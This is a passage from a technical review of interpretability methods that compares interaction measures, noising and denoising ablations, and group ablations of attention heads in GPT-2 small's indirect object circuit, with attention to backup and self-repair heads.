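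Later studies, such as *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), also use Li and Zhang's search for the sparsest split between AND and OR terms. Being able to choose the split shortens the list of nonzero terms for any table of scores. Ten players have 1,023 possible AND terms and as many OR terms, but only 1,023 scores to match after the fully masked output is subtracted. By a standard result in linear programming, at least one of the best solutions has no more than 1,023 nonzero terms. This is true even for random scores, so about half of the terms can be zero without the network having any special structure. A count of 50 to 150 is still far below 1,023, so the optimization doesn't explain all of the sparsity. Running the same procedure on shuffled scores would show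 how much it explains. The language-model counts from Qihan Ren and colleagues avoid this problem because they use only AND terms.

### Are the interactions concepts?

The Shanghai group often calls salient interactions "concepts" or "primitive inference patterns". Li and Zhang acknowledge that these interactions may be only a mathematical transformation of the output. They argue that if a network has really learned an interaction as a concept, the same interaction should recur on other inputs and in other networks, and should usually push the answer in the same direction.

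To test whether the same interactions recur across inputs, they raised the salience threshold to 10 percent of the largest dividend and listed the most frequent salient interactions in a category. A list of 30 to 100 usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions on an input. A random choice of 100 coalitions would cover about 10 percent with ten variables and 39 percent with eight. On average, a salient interaction had the same sign on more than 80 percent of inputs, where the lowest possible value is 50 percent.

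They trained two networks on the same task and checked whether the interactions salient in one were also salient in the other. About 50 percent were shared when they counted interactions above 5 percent of the largest, and as much as 95 percent when they counted only those above 30 percent. Random sets of the same size shared less than 5 percent.

Jie Ren and colleagues used a measure that includes every dividend, weighted by size, and found less agreement between networks. Two five-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights overlapped by 25 to 40 percent. Training on deliberately perturbed inputs raised the overlap to between 45 and 63 percent. The two studies are compatible if networks share their strongest interactions but differ in many weaker ones. Lou and colleagues report this pattern in language models, where shared interactions tend to involve few words and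 mostly raise the score, while the others are more numerous and largely cancel each other out.

Transfer is better evidence than sparsity alone, because interactions can fail to transfer. When Li and Zhang added wrong labels or noisy inputs to the training data, the interactions transferred less well and their signs became less consistent. In another experiment, they colored all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. The networks then relied much less on combinations of patches, since color alone was enough to classify the image. The interactions therefore reflect what a network has learned.

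Dividends don't show how a network computes its answer, since a lookup table with the same scores would have the same dividends. Agreement between networks may therefore mean only that they learned similar functions from similar data. This fits Qihan Ren and colleagues' view that sparsity comes from the task rather than the architecture.

The same limitation applies to a test in which Jie Ren and colleagues trained networks to reproduce functions with known AND and OR terms. The largest dividends overlapped with the known terms by 97 to 98 percent. This confirms that the method can recover the function a network has learned, but any network that fitted the function equally well would pass the test.

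Li and colleagues' pruning experiments seem to offer more direct evidence. They removed increasing shares of the parameters from two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19. Accuracy stayed high while pruning mainly eliminated interactions of four or more patches, and fell once pruning began to eliminate smaller ones. Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because the score is the sum of the dividends and losing larger interactions that cancel one another barely changes it. The experiments show which interactions matter for accuracy, but not that the network has a separate mechanism for each.

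The group is more cautious in its conclusions than in its terminology. Li and Zhang write that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, say that a mathematically concise interaction is not the same as a meaningful concept.

### From inputs to internal components

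That 2025 study also comes closest to measuring interactions inside a network. Its players are the ten directions along which the activations of one middle layer vary most. The researchers masked a direction by replacing the activation's value along it with the value that an average input produces. The interactions were sparser than those between input variables. Coming within 10 percent of the intact score took 0.3 percent of the AND and OR terms (about 6 of 2,048) for a small text model, the lowest share, and 31 percent (about 630) for an eight-layer network that classified television segments, the highest.

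These directions are not components that one could remove from the network. They also all lie in one layer, so the results don't show how signals combine along a path. The selection favors sparsity because it discards the many directions in which activations vary little.

Sparse interactions between words do not imply sparse interactions between heads. Suppose a model recognizes the phrase "take it easy" with ten redundant heads, any one of which is enough. The words have a single AND interaction, but the heads have 1,023 nonzero dividends, as any ten fully redundant players do.

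Qihan Ren and colleagues' main argument for their conditions doesn't apply to heads either. They expect a good classifier to handle partly hidden inputs because real images and texts are often incomplete. But ordinary training never runs a model with most of its heads missing, so there is no similar reason to expect the model's score to decline smoothly as a researcher ablates them.

Even if the counts did carry over, the list of interactions could be long. The 2025 study estimates that the number of salient interactions grows roughly as n to the power 1.9 to 2.2, where n is the number of players. Extrapolating from its experiments with about ten players to GPT-2 small's 144 heads would give about 13,000 to 56,000 interactions. GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit also has eight backup name movers, and this kind of redundancy makes a list of AND terms longer.

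## Experiments that ablate one attention head at a time

Four runs of the model are enough to measure how much one head's effect depends on the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses these runs to explain why noising and denoising give different results for the same head.

### Four runs

Take one head, a normal prompt a and an altered prompt a′. The head outputs h on the normal prompt and h′ on the altered one. Everything else in the residual stream at that point bypasses the head. Call this bypass r on the normal prompt and r′ on the altered one. Later layers receive only the sum of the two, so a researcher can build four combinations:

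| Run | Bypass | Head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | r | h | Y(a) |
| Noised | r | h′ | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoised | r′ | h | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Altered | r′ | h′ | Y(a′) |

Noising compares the normal and noised runs, and denoising compares the denoised and altered ones. Both measure what happens when the head's output changes from h′ to h, but noising does so with the normal bypass and denoising with the altered one. The difference between them is the interaction:

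INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

This is an identity, so it holds for any network and any pair of prompts. Head 9.9, the strongest name mover in the indirect object circuit, has a denoising effect of 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect, which is what ablating the head in a normal run measures, is only 0.294, or about 11% of the denoising effect.

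INT is the pair dividend in a game between the head and its bypass, so the head's Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising effects, which is about 1.43 for head 9.9. This value divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the result of either experiment.

### Curvature

Let Ψ(z) be the score as a function of the residual stream z just after the head has written to it. The four runs place z at the corners of a parallelogram. One side is the change in the head's output, δ_M = h − h′, and the other is the change in the bypass, δ_B = r − r′. INT measures how much the effect of a step along one side changes after a step along the other, which is what second derivatives describe. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

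INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. In one dimension, suppose that Ψ(z) = z², the altered run has z = 0, the head adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The denoising effect is 1² − 0² = 1, and the noising effect is 3² − 2² = 5. The interaction is 4, the product of the two steps and the second derivative, 1 × 2 × 2.

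The interaction is zero if the head or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the effects of the two steps add, as they do when Ψ is linear on the parallelogram. The effects nearly add for heads in GPT-2 small's last layer, since only one MLP and a normalization step follow them before the logits. The three last-layer heads in the circuit have interactions between 0.002 and 0.021, although one of them, 11.10, has a denoising effect of −0.849.

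The bound is hard to calculate for a real model because it requires the largest curvature over a region of activations, most of which no prompt produces. It is more useful as a guide to which experiments will have large interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the interaction in transformers compiled from short programs with Tracr. The interaction was negligible in 99 of 129 programs. The other 30 show that interactions can arise without any training, so learned redundancy can't explain all of them.

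### The choice of prompt pair

The main experiment covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. The altered prompt used the same template with three unrelated names. For example, "Mary", "John", "John" might become "Alice", "Bob", "Charlie". The ranking of heads by noising effect and the ranking by denoising effect had a rank correlation of 0.509. When the altered prompt only swapped names, the correlation rose to 0.919. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two rankings in several larger models, and in GPT-2 medium the correlation fell to 0.15.

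Swapping names seems to remove the interaction, but it also hides part of the circuit. With swapped names, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. This is probably because the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that the induction and duplicate-token heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred. When they changed the name but kept its position, patching these heads had less than 8 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. If the two prompts produce nearly the same signal in a head, δ_M is close to zero and the head has neither an interaction nor an effect.

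Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt when exploring a model, and changing everything the circuit might respond to when confirming a result. The induction heads illustrate the risk of stopping after the small changes. Two rankings can match because the experiment left out whatever would make them differ.

The original study of the circuit used mean ablation, which doesn't allow this comparison. An average activation doesn't come from any single prompt, so there is no altered run to paste the head's normal output into.

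### Heads that each ranking misses

When the names are unrelated, the two rankings differ most for these kinds of heads. Each ranking orders the 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
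| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

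The name movers have negative interactions because they are partly dispensable when the rest of the model is intact. The most striking case is head 9.6, which denoising ranks second. But noising places it among the three most harmful heads because ablating it alone raises the logit difference. Circuit-finding methods often rank heads by absolute size, which would put 9.6 ninth, but its sign would still be wrong.

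Denoising fails to show the importance of the heads that detect the repetition. It copies their signal into a prompt with three different names. The signal steers attention away from "John", which doesn't help there because the prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary". The signal matters only in combination with those names, so nearly all of the heads' noising effect is interaction. Head 8.6 matters most by noising but ranks 133rd by denoising.

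Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 appear in the top 26 by noising and 14 in the top 26 by denoising. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three, 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, have negative effects in both experiments, and ranking by absolute size would recover them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues emphasize that noising underrates the four backups that behave like name movers, but only one of these, 9.0, falls outside the top 26 by noising.

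Running both experiments is therefore an easy improvement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends doing so for a more general reason, which is that components that can change a behavior may not be necessary for it.

These ranks are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect. A head's average rank may therefore be a poor indicator of its importance on any one prompt.

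### From one head to several

INT compares a head with everything that bypasses it, but doesn't identify which other components are responsible. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate several components at once. Let Y(S) be the score after noising the components in S, so that Y(∅) is the intact score. Their theorem states that the joint damage from ablating a set C is

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ noising effects of the members + Σ xINT(T)

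where the second sum runs over all subsets T of C with at least two members, and

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

with the sum running over all subsets R of T. These cross-interactions are exactly the dividends of the damage game. The damage from ablating R is Y(∅) − Y(R), and the dividend is the alternating sum of these damages. The constant Y(∅) cancels out of any such sum over the subsets of a non-empty set, which leaves the formula for xINT. The theorem is thus the familiar fact that the dividends within a coalition add up to its value.

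For two heads, xINT is the change in one head's noising effect when the other is already ablated. A positive value suggests that the heads can substitute for each other, and a negative one suggests that one depends on the other's output. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative values. The most negative is −0.503, for S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. This fits the circuit's structure, since ablating an induction head leaves the S-inhibition heads with less signal to pass on.

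The backup heads fit their name less well. If they replace the name movers, their noising effects should grow once all three name movers are ablated. The effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which behave like name movers and have negative INT, barely change (by 0.02 or less). The effect of head 10.2, whose INT is close to zero, rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 changes sign, from −0.36 to 0.24. So a head's INT alone isn't enough to tell whether it is a backup for the name movers. Gong and colleagues identify backups by ablating the name movers first.

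The largest change comes from the negative name mover 10.7, which is not one of the backup heads. It goes from −1.25 to 0.27 when the name movers are ablated, a cross-interaction of about 1.5. The corresponding figures for all eight backups add up to about 1.1. Much of the apparent repair therefore comes from removing the opposition that 10.7 provided in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair works in general. They change a signal gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on the opposite prompt, rather than deleting it, and measure how much a later component contributes at each step. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later neurons and other directions responded almost in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure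 would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the responses at two settings in between with an R squared of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed such a line, and all seven counteracted the signal.

A straight-line relationship is still an interaction, because the later component's contribution depends on the earlier one. Here the interaction means that these heads do the same thing in the damaged model as in the intact one, but with a different input. The evidence from larger models comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and three of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small did not follow the pattern.

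Cross-interactions can also correct a description of a circuit. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. An earlier study described the first MLP layers mostly as a chain, which should make their cross-interactions negative. But ablating MLPs 1 and 2 (counting from zero) separately lowers the score by 0.374 and 0.517, while ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so their cross-interaction is positive. MLP 2 also has a positive cross-interaction with MLP 3, so it partly substitutes for both of its neighbors.

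### Ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

The theorem also applies when the players are groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 in the circuit and the 118 outside it, and ablated each group using the prompts with unrelated names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
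| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating everything did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The damages from the two separate ablations add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is −2.52, allowing for rounding.

With all heads ablated, no information about "Mary" or "John" can reach the end of the prompt, so the logit difference should be close to zero on average. The intact model's logit difference must then be about 3.7. Ablating only the circuit lowers it to about −1.1, which means "John", the wrong name, gets a higher logit than "Mary". This happens because the remaining heads still carry information about the names but, without the circuit, raise the logit of "John" relative to "Mary". Ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

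The 118 outside heads therefore help by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and hurt by 1.08 when it is not. Their Shapley value as a group is 0.18, the average of these two effects, while the circuit's is 3.49. Someone who saw only the two Shapley values would conclude that the outside heads hardly matter.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had seen the same effect in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, where they cut edges instead of ablating heads. The effect appeared when they replaced activations with those from another prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Like any dividend, the cross-interaction depends on the ablation value.

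The figure of 1.44 also measures the circuit's faithfulness. It implies that the circuit keeps about 60 percent of the behavior, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent using mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, likewise found lower faithfulness for this circuit when they replaced activations with those from other prompts than when they replaced them with averages. Some combinations of methods gave scores above 100 percent or below 0.

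### Should one remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. They take this view from epidemiology, where the same four-term difference is called mediated interaction. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives the example of acid reflux, which inflames the esophagus and can lead to cancer. If the reflux stops, the inflammation heals. In their simplified account, inflammation without reflux has no effect on cancer, so the entire effect is interaction. Subtracting the interaction would remove the disease process the study was meant to explain.

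The induction heads are a close parallel, since they have a large effect when a name is repeated and none otherwise. Each way of avoiding the interaction misses some effect of this kind. Denoising excludes the interaction by definition and misses the heads that detect repetition. Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction but hides the induction heads. Treating a group of heads as one component hides the interactions among its members, and the group still interacts with the heads outside it.

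Reporting INT also takes little compute. The same normal and altered runs work for every head, so a pair of prompts requires 290 runs in total for GPT-2 small. Measuring the cross-interactions of all pairs of heads requires another 10,296 runs.

The argument gives weaker support for interpreting INT by itself. The S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers both have positive INT, but for different reasons. The S-inhibition heads help only when the names are there to act on, while the negative name movers do harm that the rest of the intact model partly offsets. INT also changes with the prompt pair, so it describes a head only in a particular comparison. It is most useful for showing that a single ablation is not enough and for choosing which groups to ablate next.

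### Relying on one circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their numbers because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function. They note that heads in other models or tasks may not divide as cleanly. In a network where each head has several functions, INT would combine many relationships into one number.

Even this circuit is less reliable as a reference than its popularity suggests. Shi and colleagues tested whether it performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates the behavior, and whether all of its edges are necessary. The circuit failed all three tests, and about 20 percent of its edges could be removed with little effect. Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three.

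Other sets of connections can also do the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a search to find sets of edges in GPT-2 that work alone but overlap as little as possible. Using only one of two such sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, the model chose the right name every time. The sets shared only 96 edges. An optimized search can find routes that the intact model barely uses, so this doesn't refute the original account. But without the first set, the model was right only 46 percent of the time, even though over 90 percent of the second set was still in place. Either the few shared edges are essential or the rest of the network interferes, as the 118 heads outside the original circuit do.

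The average over prompts may also combine several circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, including this one. The circuits depended on the template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A head's average INT over 15 templates could therefore combine a strong interaction in some templates with none in others.

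Larger models may also do the task differently. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names. The noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 in that model, and explaining the disagreement would require a map of its heads as detailed as the one for GPT-2 small.

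## Experiments that ablate attention heads in groups

No single ablation in the intact toy model reveals B, because A can always perform the same function. Two recent experiments on GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit measure joint effects to find heads like B. One removes a chosen group of heads and then retests every other head. The other tests all 1,024 combinations of ten heads.

### Testing every head twice

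Gong and colleagues call the first method conditional co-ablation. The researcher chooses a primary set P, here the three name movers, and ablates every other head u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing P. If D(S) is the damage from ablating the heads in S, the two effects are

with P intact: D(u)

with P ablated: D(P and u) − D(P)

Ablating a backup head has a small effect the first time and a larger effect the second. Ablating an irrelevant head has no effect either time. Subtracting the first effect from the second discounts heads that already mattered the first time.

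The difference is exactly the sum of the damage dividends of all coalitions that link u to at least one member of P. D(P and u) is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions within P and u together, and D(P) is the sum of those within P, so subtracting D(P) leaves the coalitions that contain u. One of these is u by itself, whose dividend is D(u), and subtracting D(u) removes it. With three name movers, seven coalitions remain for each head: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures only the sum of their dividends, not each dividend separately.

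In the toy model, the damage dividends are 6 for C, 6 for AB, −6 for ABC and 0 for the rest. If P is A alone, B's effect rises from 0 to 6, which is the dividend of AB. If P contains both A and C, B's effect stays at 0, because nothing works without C. The formula also gives 0, since the dividends of AB, BC and ABC sum to 6 + 0 − 6 = 0. The researcher therefore finds B only by removing A and leaving C in place.

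The ranking uses the size of each effect. Gong and colleagues record how ablating a head changes the logits of all possible next tokens, and take the variance of these changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities for the tokens. This measure does not require knowing the right answer. A head's score is the variance with P ablated minus the variance with P intact. But an effect can change a lot while its size shrinks. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the effect of negative name mover 10.7 went from −1.25 to 0.27 when the name movers were ablated, so its square fell from 1.56 to 0.07. A ranking by growth in the squared effect would put 10.7 near the bottom, although this head contributes a great deal to the repair.

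### Eleven heads that cover for one another

| Heads ablated | Separate damages added up | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The intact model's margin between the right name and the wrong one is 2.57. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the damage expected from removing them separately. With the two groups as players, their damage dividend is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, and their Shapley values are 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. These nearly equal values don't reflect that the name movers write most of the answer in the intact model.

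A head's direct contribution is how much its own output favors the right name over the wrong one. In the intact model, the name movers together contribute 2.52 and the backups 0.57. Ablating the name movers raises the backups' contribution to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17. So the eight documented backups supply only about half of the compensation that comes from heads. Much of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), how strongly these heads act on this task depends entirely on the name movers, and the backups compensate by a different mechanism.

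Even with all eleven heads ablated, about half of the margin survives.

### How well the ranking finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight documented backup heads fell in the ranking. Their main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

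| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth, counting only pair interactions with each name mover | 0.927 |
| Growth when the name movers are removed | 0.941 |
| Growth when matched wrong sets are removed | 0.40 |

For the last row, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is disturbed. The primary set need not be complete, since removing a single name mover also gives an AUC of 0.94. But adding unrelated heads to the set lowers the AUC, to 0.74 with four of them.

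The pair interactions alone rank these heads nearly as well as the full sum, so the triples and the group of four add little.

Despite its AUC of 0.941, the ranking is less useful to someone who can follow up on only a few heads. The top eight heads include four of the eight backups, and the top 20 include six. Dividing the second effect by the first instead of subtracting puts all eight backups in the top 20, but the ratio becomes unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

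The labels also favor conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups by what heads did after the name movers were removed, which is close to what the method measures. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads from attention patterns, copying behavior and weak direct contributions, all measured in the intact model. The method scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so circular labels don't explain the result.

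They also prove that some backups are undetectable from a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. To illustrate this, one can add a component that nothing reads to the toy model. Ablating that component has no effect, and ablating B also has no effect while A is present. However, the proof assumes a perfectly dormant backup and covers only scores that consider one head at a time. For the eight documented backups, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93 without any ablation. Ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96, although this requires already knowing what name movers do. The intact model therefore contains enough information to find these particular backups.

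### Whether the selected heads carry the repair

A head could change its output when the name movers are ablated without helping to restore the margin. To test whether these responses help, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding a chosen set of heads at their outputs from the intact model. Holding the documented backups fixed lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and holding the method's top eight heads fixed lowered it by a further 0.90. Random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A larger drop does not mean that a set matches the documented backups better, since holding fixed the eight heads whose output best tracked the name movers lowered the margin by 1.97.

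The method did less well at reproducing the effect of removing the documented backups. Ablating the name movers together with the method's top eight heads gave a margin that differed by 0.99 on average from the margin after ablating them together with the eight documented backups. For random sets, the difference was 1.24.

The backups seem to respond gradually as the name movers are weakened, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant heads that an ablation activates. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' outputs down in steps of 25 percent, the average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is almost exactly linear, which fits the proportional responses that Ahmad and colleagues found.

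### Other circuits and other models

No other model has documented backups, so the wider tests use indirect measures. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of primary set (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each in three versions. They compared each head's score with the amount of repair it carried, which they measured by holding the head's output fixed on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. These correlations are too weak for the scores to identify individual heads reliably.

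The second test covered eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on random sequences that repeat. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by the method being tested. They then divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing the same four heads and ten random ones. Conditional co-ablation beat random selection on all eight models, with ratios from 1.88 to 22.46 and an average of 6.70 across model families. A gradient-based score from the intact model averaged slightly higher, at 6.86. Single ablation averaged only 4.20, but its gap with conditional co-ablation comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without that model, single ablation averages 4.41 and conditional co-ablation 3.55.

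The clear advantage in the indirect object circuit therefore did not carry over. The test may also be a poor one for backup heads, because it measures total damage, which can come from ablating heads that already matter in the intact model.

The method takes little enough compute to try elsewhere. GPT-2 small needs 283 runs per prompt besides the intact run, and Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one GPU.

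### All 1,024 coalitions of ten heads

Conditional co-ablation requires choosing a primary set and measures one sum of interactions per head for that set. Aghilar and colleagues instead picked ten heads from the circuit and measured every coalition of them. The ten are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. They used mean ablation, with averages from prompts that contain three different names, and left the model's other heads intact. Five rounds of 30 prompts each took about 21 minutes on a single CPU.

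"Attributing Model Behavior to Interacting Paths with Cooperative Game Theory" reports unique, redundant and synergistic parts for each head, as it does for three-way XOR, here measured in logit difference. Each head has 512 possible coalitions of the other nine, and its gain alone is its gain when all nine are ablated. The unique part is the head's smallest gain, the redundant part is its gain alone minus its smallest gain, and the synergistic part is its largest gain minus its gain alone. The three parts therefore add up to the largest gain.

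| Head | Group | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
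| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Aghilar and colleagues emphasize heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which add nothing or do harm by themselves but add 0.78, 0.53 and 0.44 in the right coalition. They conclude that ordinary patching of single heads would miss these three. That conclusion depends on how a head is tested alone. In their experiment, a name mover such as 9.9 or 10.0 has to work without the S-inhibition heads that steer it away from "John", so it is not surprising that it helps little. In the denoising experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a restored name mover's activation comes from a normal run, in which the S-inhibition heads were working, and 9.9 and 10.0 rank first and third. Only head 4.11 looks unimportant in both experiments.

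The synergistic part doesn't show how many partners a head needs, because the best coalition may contain all nine other heads. For pairs, synergy and redundancy are again the largest positive and negative mixed differences, taken over the 256 coalitions of the other eight heads. Head 5.5 has an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003 with the S-inhibition heads. It has no synergy with duplicate-token head 3.0 and a redundancy of 0.226. Both results match the known circuit, where heads 5.5 and 3.0 carry the same signal to the S-inhibition heads by different routes. Head 4.11 also depends on other heads, and has a synergy of 0.282 with head 5.5, which relies on its output. The name movers have an average synergy of 0.203 with the S-inhibition heads.

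The results for pairs of heads of the same kind are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues expected these pairs to be mainly redundant and report that they are, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy, both among the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and among the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039).

### The trouble with extremes

Unlike averages, extremes can support claims about every coalition. Head 7.9 has a unique part of 0.366, so removing it weakens the behavior by at least that much on average over the prompts, whichever of the other nine heads are working. This guarantee would be useful to someone who wants to weaken a behavior without knowing what else might change.

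The guarantee holds only for the chosen players. When Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads, 23 of them from the original circuit, the unique part of head 7.9 fell to 0.182 and that of S-inhibition head 8.6 fell from 0.320 to 0.016. The synergistic part of name mover head 9.9 rose from 0.586 to 2.560. Some of this change is unavoidable, because every coalition in the smaller game also occurs in the larger one, with the additional heads intact. Adding players therefore cannot raise the smallest gain or lower the largest. A large range between the two may mostly reflect the number of heads the researcher included.

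Head 9.6 breaks this rule. Its smallest gain is −1.214 with ten heads but −1.061 with 26, which is impossible if both analyses covered all coalitions on the same prompts. The 26-head analysis probably left out the coalition that produces the minimum, since covering every coalition would have meant testing 67 million. Different prompts could also explain the gap.

The extremes also don't show how common an effect is. The synergistic part of head 10.0 would be 1.018 whether the head added that much in one coalition out of 512 or in half of them. A histogram of the 512 gains, computed from the same 1,024 scores, would be more informative than three numbers. It would also show whether the −1.214 of head 9.6 is typical. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this value as backup behavior, although 9.6 is one of the three primary name movers.

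### Do the backups really back up the name movers?

Gong and colleagues find that the backup heads become more important when the name movers are ablated, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that three of the eight backup heads barely react. The first study mainly replaces activations with zeros, while the second uses activations from a matching prompt with three unrelated names.

The choice of replacement activation could affect how later heads respond. A name mover with a zero activation writes nothing, but one with an activation from another prompt may still write an irrelevant name. A later head that responds to whether any name is present would then react only to the zero activation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) takes replacements from unrelated text, for which the replaced head's direct effect is close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues put such choices on a common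 scale, where 1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal on the opposite prompt, and 0 is halfway between them. If the signal is 4 on the normal prompt and 2 on the opposite prompt, replacing it with zero gives −3 on this scale, far outside the range that the two prompts span.

In both studies, though, the average drop from ablating one backup head is larger without the name movers than in the intact model. It rises from 0.046 to 0.102 in the first study and from 0.056 to 0.188 in the second. The results conflict for individual heads, and a third set of results is relevant to some of those heads.

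| Backup | Change in effect when the name movers are ablated (matching prompt) | Largest gain in the 26-head analysis (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.015 | 1.018 |
| 9.0 | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| 10.1 | 0.017 | 0.106 |
| 9.7 | 0.028 | not included |
| 11.9 | 0.066 | not included |
| 10.6 | 0.097 | 0.513 |
| 10.2 | 0.260 | not included |
| 11.2 | 0.596 | 0.409 |

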